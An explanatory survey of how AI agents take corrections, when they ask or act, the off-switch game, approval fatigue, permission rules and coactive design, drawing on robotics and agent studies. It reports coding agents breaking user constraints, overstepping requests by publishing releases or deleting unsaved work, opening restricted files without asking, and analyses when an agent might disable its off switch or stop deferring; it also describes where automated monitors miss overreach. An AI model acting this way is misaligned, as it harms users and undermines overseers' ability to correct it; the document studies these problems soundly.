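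Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested but since surpassed, completed 55 per cent of the tasks after receiving new information and 13 per cent without it. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the update. The comparison shows that the agent used the new information, but it doesn't measure how much the delay in receiving it reduced the agent's success rate.

In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. It had already entered a starting point on a map website and requested a route when the user said the journey should start at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the website recalculate the route before answering.

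A user who saw the agent acknowledge the message would probably have assumed the correction had worked. The agent would give better evidence by reporting the times together with the starting point shown on the page the times came from.

### How far a correction reaches

If an agent is archiving reports and the user says "Not that file," the user could mean that the agent should skip this one report or a whole class of reports, such as safety audits or anything edited this month. Or the user may have wanted to archive only duplicates, in which case the agent has misunderstood the goal.

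If the agent reads the correction too narrowly, it will soon move another report that should stay, and the user can object again. If it reads the correction too broadly, it will leave reports in place that should be moved, which the user can overlook much more easily.

The agent often doesn't have to guess right away. It can put this report back, hold off on other audits and recently edited reports, and continue with the reports that no plausible reading of the correction covers. It should also tell the user how it understood the correction. A short message such as "I have put this audit back and paused the other 11" gives the user something definite to accept or reject.

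A correction can also affect an agent's later tasks. *RLVF* (2024) reports that language models that learn from spoken or written feedback tend to apply it to requests where it is irrelevant. The paper's training method substantially reduced this problem, and the model followed the feedback only slightly less often where it did apply.

### A push as evidence about the goal

Roboticists have worked out how an agent can use a correction to learn what its objective should be. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a coffee mug too high above a table, and someone pushes it down. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) argues that the push is evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. Robots have traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance. They give way, then return to their original path as soon as the person lets go, so the person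 has to keep pushing.

The robot scores each path by features such as how close the mug stays to the table and how upright it is. Each feature has a weight, and the robot plans the path with the highest weighted total. The person knows the right weights, but the robot has only an estimate of them.

When someone pushes the arm, the robot first works out what path the person seems to want. It bends its planned path at the point of the push and spreads the change smoothly over the rest. It then updates its weights:

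θ(new) = θ(old) + α × [Φ(person's path) − Φ(robot's path)]

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature totals along a path, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push.

Suppose the robot gives closeness to the table a weight of 0 and uprightness a weight of 1, and α is 0.1. A downward push raises the closeness total from 2 to 6. It also tilts the mug slightly, which lowers the uprightness total from 8 to 7. The closeness weight becomes 0 + 0.1 × (6 − 2) = 0.4, and the uprightness weight becomes 1 + 0.1 × (7 − 8) = 0.9. The robot replans with these weights and keeps the mug lower for the rest of the journey. Because it has changed its objective as well as its path, it will also keep the mug low over a second table.

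The rule follows from the assumption that the likelihood of a person pushing towards a path rises exponentially with how well that path serves their real objective, after allowing for the effort of pushing. This resembles the assumption in the mathematics of legible motion, except that here the robot observes the person. To react in real time, the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights and doesn't track how uncertain that estimate is.

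In the example, the robot also learned to care slightly less about keeping the mug upright, which the person never intended. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) calls this unintended learning. Its remedy is to assume that each push is meant to change one feature, and to update only the one the person most likely had in mind. In a simplified version, that is the feature that changed most. The weight for closeness would still rise to 0.4, but the weight for uprightness would stay at 1. The drawback is that someone who did want to change two features would have to push at least twice.

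Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original rule with ten people with technical backgrounds. The robot started with the wrong objective and had to learn to keep a cup upright, lower it or carry it around a laptop. People used less force and spent less time in contact with the learning robot than with one that gave way and then returned to its path. The learning robot's movements were also closer to the desired ones. People rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot.

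But they did not find the learning robot's reactions any easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". A robot that changes its objective after a correction may do the right thing and still leave the person unsure what it has learned.

The test was also easier than most real corrections. The researchers chose the objectives and showed participants the desired movement, and the robot already had the relevant features. A robot with no feature for laptops would have to attribute a push away from one to something else, such as distance from the table.

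### Corrections in words

Words can narrow down what a correction refers to. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) turns sentences into changes to the objective function that a robot's planner tries to minimise. A sentence can give the robot a new goal, a constraint or an intermediate step. On tasks where the original planner had failed, the robot succeeded 81 per cent of the time after one correction and 93 per cent after two. The system in *No, to the Right* (2023) accepts corrections such as "tilt down a little bit" at any point during a movement.

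Other researchers have tried to make corrections last. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) describes a robot that extracts general knowledge from a correction and looks it up in later tasks, to reduce the average number of corrections per task.

Storing a correction is easier than getting a language-model agent to follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected cases from real coding sessions in which an agent had broken a rule the user had set in a correction. They then gave six models 19 new tasks to which such rules applied. The models followed 32 per cent of the applicable rules with no record of them, 43 per cent when a memory system retrieved past corrections, and 55 per cent when the prompt listed all the rules. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

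Compliance rose to 70 per cent when the researchers wrote each rule with explicit conditions and used a separate check to test the agent's work against it. The tasks contained only 29 preferences, so these figures are rough, but the gain from checking is large.

The full system, TellOnce, also decides how long a correction should last. It discards instructions that apply only to the current task, and it can limit a rule to one project or apply it to all of them. If the scope remains unclear, it leaves the rule inactive. The user's current instructions take precedence over learned rules. These cautious choices mean the user will sometimes have to repeat a correction, but that seems better than having an agent refuse to archive anything because of an instruction about one report.

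### When the correction is wrong

People can be mistaken when they correct an agent. In *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a simulated household robot can accept a correction, reject it, check it or ask the speaker. It picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

In one case, the robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the simulated user says the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way, so it gives the claim a probability of 0.5. If the loss from a wrong decision is 1, accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected loss of 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking in the cabinet, so the robot looks. It finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction.

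In 340 further scenarios, the robot also used knowledge of where objects are usually found, which reduced the effort of checking and asking. It still judged 98.8 per cent of the corrections properly. But the simulation supplied every claim in a standard form and the complete contents of every cabinet, and agents rarely get evidence that clear.

The method also applies only to claims that can be true or false, such as "the salt is in that cabinet." "Don't open that cabinet" is an instruction, and the user may be entitled to give it whatever the cabinet contains. If the instruction seems to rest on a false belief, the agent can tell the user and still leave the cabinet shut.

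### The off-switch game

People can correct an agent only if it lets them. An agent with a fixed goal may have a reason to resist, because a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it has been switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give an agent a reason not to disable its off switch.

In the game, the robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action has some value *U* to the person, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but isn't given the value of *U*.

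If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action when *U* is positive and prevent it when *U* is negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, because it then learns from the person's decision. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from their decision, and waiting would never beat the best choice the robot could make alone.

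The following numbers are an illustration, not taken from the paper. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Now suppose the agent waits for a person who judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad:

value of waiting = 0.8 × *q* × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − *q*) × 20 = 12*q* − 4

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if *q* is above two thirds. It is worth 8 with a perfect judge, 6.8 if *q* is 0.9, and 3.2 if *q* is 0.6. The agent's reason to defer depends on how well the person understands the case, so an agent has more reason to defer when it makes its work easier to judge.

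Reviewers usually make mistakes at different rates on good and bad work. With the Flowchart summaries that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, participants accepted 92 per cent of right answers but caught only 39 per cent of wrong ones. At those rates, waiting for approval would be worth 8 × 0.92 − 4 × 0.61, or about 4.9. That is still better than acting alone, because these reviewers rarely blocked good work. If a reviewer approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting alone.

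The more confident the agent is, the less reason it has to wait. If the agent in the illustration thought the action was 99 per cent likely to be good, waiting would be better only if *q* was above 0.98. A completely certain agent would defer only to someone who never made mistakes. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot, which keeps a single best estimate of its objective, would have the same difficulty in this game.

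Designers can't solve the problem by making agents as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too much uncertainty chooses badly and becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They recommend that an agent's uncertainty match how much it knows.

### What the game assumes

The game assumes that the robot's only aim is to serve the person, and that the person's choices reflect what is good for them. Nobody has shown how to guarantee the first assumption in a language-model agent.

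When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, they assume that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The chance that the person allows the action is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. Someone who follows this formula almost never allows a disastrous action. But the people who missed silent defects in code did so because the tests passed, and a worse defect could have been just as well hidden. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to other patterns of belief and error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) addresses cases in which the person and the agent see different things, which is the normal situation with a long run.

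The original game also has only one decision, and the robot can learn about *U* only from how the person uses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot could learn about *U* in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### Accepting a correction that looks mistaken

By this reasoning, an agent may override anyone it considers a poor enough judge. A critic can object that people need an off switch most when the agent's judgement has failed, so the agent should accept correction even when it expects the person to be wrong.

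The illustration shows how strong this objection is. If *q* is 0.6, the agent calculates that acting alone is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 3.2, so waiting loses 0.8. But if the agent is overconfident and the action really has only a 50 per cent chance of being good, acting alone is worth −5 and waiting is worth −1, so waiting saves 4. Always waiting is therefore the better policy if there is more than a one in six chance that the agent is this overconfident.

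A defender of the game can reply that a well-designed agent would include that chance in its estimate. It would then judge the action less likely to be good and decide to wait without needing a special rule. This is correct, but it assumes that the agent can estimate how unreliable it is, and the objection concerns agents that can't.

As an agent gathers evidence about what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them, even if it has drawn the wrong conclusion. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* cites an article on the website Arbital that calls this the "problem of fully updated deference".

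Earlier, in 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent indifferent to being switched off, so that it would not need to judge the person. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach could at best produce an agent with no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off, neither of which is much use.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of when an agent should not accept being switched off. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But this is an argument about who should have the switch. The car's designers can give the switch to a parent, and the car then doesn't need to assess the parent's judgement each time it is used.

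How much an agent should defer also depends on the kind of correction. Stopping when an authorised person says so usually loses nothing but time, so an agent can reasonably do it whenever asked and say if it disagrees. Stopping must still mean reaching a safe state, which for a car means pulling over. But an instruction to delete an archive could do permanent damage if obeyed by mistake, so the agent has good reason to check it before carrying it out. The agent can do so without resisting the person's power to stop it.

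### How people correct coding agents

People interrupt agents fairly rarely. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving individual actions, in over 40 per cent of sessions compared with about 20 per cent for new users.

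Anthropic's explanation is that new users interrupt less because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent longer or harder tasks, where there are more occasions to interrupt.

An agent that treats every correction as evidence should consider why the person interrupted. In 32 per cent of cases, people wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5 per cent wanted to change the requirements. In another 14 per cent, people already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, so the agent should not infer from these interruptions that it had the wrong goal.

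Most corrections seem to come after the agent has finished a turn. Tang and colleagues cite a study of coding sessions in which developers interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of interactions but objected to its output in 41 per cent of turns.

In their own 20,574 sessions, the most common problem was the agent breaking an explicit constraint, in 38 per cent of the 16,118 episodes. In 27 per cent, the agent misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left something important unspecified. In 10 per cent, it went beyond the request, for example by changing code when the developer had only asked a question. Like false reports, broken constraints made up a growing share of episodes over time. Repeating a constraint that was already clear may not stop the agent from breaking it, which is a reason to have software check that the agent complies.

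In about 90 per cent of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8 per cent did damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In some of these, the agent published a release without confirmation or deleted work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. Damage by agents run from the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, was more likely to affect things outside the code.

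Tang and colleagues could see how an episode ended in only 9 per cent of cases. In 91 per cent of those 1,504 episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 6 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in 3 per cent. These figures probably understate both self-corrections, because a developer may never object to a problem that the agent fixes unprompted, and takeovers, because a developer can fix the code without mentioning it in the chat. Takeovers were most common when the agent had done more than the developer asked, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to reverse.

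How well people redirect an agent also seems to depend on how well they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about five actions in response to a typical prompt from a novice and about 12 in response to one from an expert.

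The difference was clearest in sessions that ran into trouble. Among these, 4 per cent of novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15 per cent of experts' sessions. Novices gave up with no code written in 19 per cent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the work.

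"Expert" here means someone who knows the task, not necessarily a programmer. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell the agent exactly which rules a script must follow and spot the case it gets wrong.

Part of the result may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. A language model rated each user's expertise from the session itself, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. Someone who redirected the agent successfully was therefore more likely to be rated an expert. Testing users before the session would show more clearly how much their knowledge helped.

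## When the agent should ask, report or carry on

An agent can prevent some corrections by asking before it acts. It can also act and then report what it did, or carry on without sending a message. Questions and reports take up a person's attention, and a question may hold up the work, so the agent has to judge whether each one is worth sending.

### What a question is worth

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treats this as a problem of expected value. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that they wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The value of acting is

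*p* × (value if the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value if the user doesn't)

The program calculates the values of asking and of doing nothing in the same way, then picks the option with the highest value. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted appointment, but asking also delays an appointment the user does want. LookOut therefore did nothing when *p* was low, asked when it was in the middle and acted when it was high.

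An agent that already has a task knows that the user wants something, but may be unsure what. Suppose a user says "delete last year's drafts", and the agent thinks this means the calendar year, though it could mean the financial year. A correct guess is worth 10, a wrong one costs 30 and asking costs 1. The user's answer leads to the right files either way, so asking is worth 9. Acting is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 30, which is more than 9 only if *p* is above 97.5 per cent. An agent that is 95 per cent sure should still ask. In general, the confidence an agent needs before it acts without asking is

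1 − cost of asking ÷ (value of a right guess − value of a wrong guess)

This threshold depends heavily on how easily a mistake can be undone. If the agent moves the drafts to a recycle bin and putting a mistake right subtracts only 2, a wrong guess is still worth 8, so the agent can act whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. If a wrong guess would destroy the only copy of something important and subtract 1,000, the agent needs to be 99.9 per cent sure.

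But someone has to notice a mistake before they can reverse it. If the user notices only half of the agent's wrong guesses, and the rest are still worth −30, a wrong guess is worth −11 on average and the threshold goes back up to about 95 per cent. A short report, such as "moved 43 drafts from January to December to the bin", could help. If it led the user to notice nine mistakes in ten, the threshold would fall to about 83 per cent, ignoring the time it takes to read the report. Reporting afterwards therefore suits reversible actions, but the agent should ask before taking irreversible ones.

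Whether an agent should act or ask also depends on how busy the user is. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should be slower to act then. An agent working in the background, however, interrupts the user when it asks a question. If asking a busy user counts as a harm of 4 instead of 1, the agent in the example can act without asking when it is more than 90 per cent sure. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people wanted time to read them. When it couldn't identify a day, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing.

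The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is 98 per cent sure but right only 80 per cent of the time will act, and gain 2 on average when it could have gained 9 by asking. Underconfidence loses much less. An agent that is 90 per cent sure but right 99 per cent of the time will ask, and gain 9 when it could have gained 9.6 on average by acting. When mistakes do serious harm, designers should therefore worry more about overconfidence.

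### Whether agents ask when they should

In most tests, agents have asked too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one benchmark on which ten models consistently asked too little, and more so as conversations went on. On another benchmark it cites, agents tended to invent the missing details of a tool call.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from tasks that agents could otherwise do, and provided a simulated user who could supply them. On one set of 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every original task. It succeeded on 47 per cent when details were missing, and on 78 per cent when it could also ask the user for them. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 per cent. On coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

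Agents asked fewer questions when told the user was busy. Across 300 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told the user was sitting there waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. The questions raised its score for partial progress by 26 points in the first case and 17 in the second.

Many gaps in a task become visible only once work has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with three to five gaps each. One database question, for example, uses the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11 per cent when it had only the task description. An agent that asked questions only while planning would miss most of these gaps.

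Given all the information, four models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they solved 5 to 39 per cent. The drop is steeper than it would be in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that are practically impossible to pass without filling every gap. They also penalise agents for asking too much. Their score is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

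where precision is the share of questions that are relevant and recall is the share of gaps they fill. An agent that filled 80 per cent of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8 per cent of them relevant, would score 0.15 out of 1.

Newer models have the same weakness, and it is worst for unstated limits. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks with four harnesses (the software around the model). When the instructions left out the goal, agents completed only 14 per cent of runs. When the instructions left out a constraint, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents completed 78 per cent, about as many as with full instructions, but every completed run broke the constraint.

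That last result follows partly from the test's design, since an agent can't knowingly obey a rule nobody has stated. But the agents could have asked before opening a file of passwords, and they rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 points when a constraint was missing.

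A likely reason is that the agent can keep working when a constraint is missing, but not when a goal is. The expected-value rule doesn't help if the agent never notices that there is a choice to ask about, as happened in the fruit-fly run.

How often agents asked depended on the harness as well as the model. They asked in 27 per cent of the underspecified runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 9 to 11 per cent with the other three. Telling a model to ask may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their training method separately rewards asking only when a query is ambiguous and asking questions whose answers make the correct response more likely.

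### How often agents stop in practice

In ordinary use, agents stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it on the most complex tasks.

The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its stops. It asked for test results or other diagnostic information in 21 per cent, clarification of a vague request in 13 per cent, and approval for an action in 11 per cent. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, that some questions may be unnecessary, and that features such as plan mode may affect the count. The figures also can't include times when the agent should have asked but didn't, which the benchmarks measure.

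### Approval fatigue

Agents often ask for permission rather than information. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, and that people see so many of them that they stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue.

The 93 per cent acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If 93 of every 100 proposed actions are fine, a careful reviewer would accept the same share. It would be better evidence if people became more likely to accept bad actions as they saw more prompts.

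Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer gets too many requests. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum reliability of 20 per cent. An automatic guard scores 125 proposed actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. When the guard sent 64 per cent of the actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 per cent when it sent them all.

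Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue. It shows that asking about everything could be less safe than asking about fewer things, but not how much asking is too much for real reviewers. The test actions were also deliberately hard to judge, so the guard let many dangerous ones through.

### Asking for fewer approvals

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and asking people to approve only those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain, or that have large or external effects. It also proposes limiting each reviewer's workload. If requests exceed the limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

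Asking only before irreversible actions could remove most prompts. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8 per cent of actions by agents built on its models appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified each action in isolation, and a series of reversible actions can add up to something much harder to undo.

Another response is batch review, in which the agent finishes a complete piece of work and shows all the changes together. A person can then spot a file that doesn't belong with the other 40, which is hard to do from 41 separate prompts. Batching works for changes the agent can hold back or undo, but not for emails it has already sent. A sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage, removes the need for many approvals. But Anthropic says sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs network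 access breaks the isolation.

Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A second model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the run stops and the person decides.

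The screening is meant to catch cases like one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In Anthropic's tests, the screening wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample probably leaves out the least noticeable cases. Anthropic calls auto mode a big improvement on having no checks, but not a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

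### Rules that people write in advance

People could also avoid repeated prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's goals and 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

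One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the group to decide on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How the group decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
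|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic screening | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Their own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

When people approved every action, the assistant completed 94 per cent of the necessary actions. With automatic screening it completed 97 per cent, and completion was also high when users wrote their own rules. People who wrote rules received fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they did not reliably save time when the time spent setting the rules was included.

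The rules gave weak protection mainly because people put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked, they approved 67 per cent of the overreach, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve every action and 46 per cent in the screening group. People had themselves approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under the rules. A "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach involving private information without stopping anything necessary, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category.

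People approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said before the task the assistant should never take. Not every approval was a mistake, though. All 31 people whose rules triggered a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and they may have been glad of it. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so that feeling is a poor measure of how well a design protects them.

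The gap between the rules group and those who approved every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the gap with automatic screening did not. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, though results were similar among the participants originally assigned at random. The simulation was also short, and participants had nothing at stake. The study doesn't show why the rules group approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risks.

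### The dispute over reduced supervision

Researchers disagree about what happens when people supervise agents less closely. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that even if nobody watches each step, someone still has to set the agent's permissions, check the results and repair any damage. They examined 63 public papers and documents on agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent used tools and 37 how the system recorded its actions, but only six made clear where a person could step in, and only two how to recover from a mistake. The sample was not representative, and some systems may have controls that their documents leave out, so this is evidence only of what outsiders can see.

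*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they don't practise to the supervision of agents. It concludes that supervising an agent wears down the skills that supervision requires, and adds that training agents on approvals from supervisors who have lost those skills could weaken oversight further. Some evidence supports the loss of skill, mostly from older kinds of automation and from people using AI to write or code. The effect of training on such approvals is a hypothesis.

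On the other side, Turan and Anthropic argue that constant prompts produce oversight in name only. People's attention is limited, so an agent should ask for it only when a decision needs it. Anthropic says the important thing is "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Experienced users interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still watching.

The two sides recommend many of the same things. Mitchell and colleagues also favour batch review and explicit confirmation before consequential steps. Shi and DiFranzo accept that constant approval causes fatigue, and want checkpoints before changes that are hard to reverse. The two sides still disagree about whether someone who sees only the rare important request can judge it. Someone who gets a single request after six hours may have no idea what the agent has been doing, while someone who has approved 200 routine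 steps has at least some.

In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action still let 40 per cent of the overreach through, as critics of constant prompts would expect. But cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not help people judge the overreach better, although it should have if the number of prompts was the problem. Eighteen prompts in about two minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after 300.

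An organisation could test whether its own reviewers catch more errors when they see every request or only the consequential ones. Both Mitchell and colleagues and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommend planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them. The organisation could plant the same errors for a group of reviewers under each arrangement and compare how many each group had caught after a few months.

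## Deriving design requirements from a joint task

Whether someone can judge an agent's request for approval depends largely on what designers decided much earlier about what the agent would show, when it would stop and which of its actions a person could change. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer a method for deriving these choices from the task itself. They developed it for robots, but it needs only a list of the task's steps and an honest assessment of who can do each one.

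### Why the level of autonomy is a poor guide

Designers have often split a job into tasks and given each one to whichever partner, human or machine, does it better. Because the better choice can change during the job, some later systems move tasks back and forth or adjust their own level of autonomy, which is roughly how much they do without asking. Johnson and colleagues had built such systems and found it hard to decide what to adjust and when, and to predict how a change would affect the rest of the work. They also object that dividing up tasks leaves out whatever the partners have to do together. For example, if a person books the flights and an agent books the hotel, each can do a competent job and the room can still be for the wrong night.

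In an earlier study, *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues paired each of 24 students with a software agent in a simple game. The two could not see each other and had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The agent never made a mistake. Its four versions ranged from one in which the student ordered every movement to one that could do the whole job alone. Every version reported only that it had finished a task.

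As the agent's autonomy rose, students found it less demanding to work with but harder to follow and anticipate. The most autonomous agent more often duplicated the student's work by carrying a block of the same colour, and more often blocked a doorway the student needed. More autonomous agents spent far less time idle, but their teams did not clearly finish sooner.

The case against high autonomy is weaker than it first looks. Differences in completion time were not statistically significant. The paper notes that 83 per cent of students were not at their fastest with the most autonomous agent, but with four versions, we would expect 75 per cent by chance. No version told the student what it was about to do, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of withholding that information. Johnson and colleagues themselves want agents that can both work independently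 and coordinate well.

### What the partners need from each other

*Coactive Design* starts from interdependence, meaning the relationships partners use to manage what they need from each other. A need is hard if the work cannot continue until it is met, as when a bank refuses a payment until the cardholder confirms it. A need is soft if meeting it helps but isn't required, as when one partner mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft needs.

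Meeting one need can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Someone who lets an agent search for hotels likewise needs a way to find out which ones it left out.

Johnson and colleagues sort the resulting requirements under three headings, and each applies to both partners:

- **Observability:** each partner makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible, and can read the other's signals.
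- **Predictability:** each acts in ways the other can plan around, and takes the other's likely actions into account. The word also covers inferring a goal from actions, which Dragan and colleagues call legibility.
- **Directability:** each can influence the other and accept influence, whether through a command or a hint such as a warning.

A travel agent program might therefore need to see whether its user has opened an itinerary, predict that she will be offline during a flight, and draw her attention to a fare that is about to expire. Designers should provide only as much of each property as they need for the relationships they want to support, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

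### From colours to requirements

The main tool is the interdependence analysis table. Its rows list the steps of a task and the capacities each step requires, such as knowledge and skills. Its columns list the possible arrangements, each with one partner performing the step and the others supporting. The designer colours each cell, and the colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

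| Colour | Partner performing the step | Partner supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help, or the step will fail |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

For example, a robot may be able to steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudge whether it could drive through one. The robot is rated yellow for that judgement, and so is a person who could help. If the designer wants the person to help, the design has three requirements: the person has to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask before it proceeds, and the person's answer has to change what the robot does. A 2001 system by Terrence Fong met all three by sending the person a picture with a yes-or-no question.

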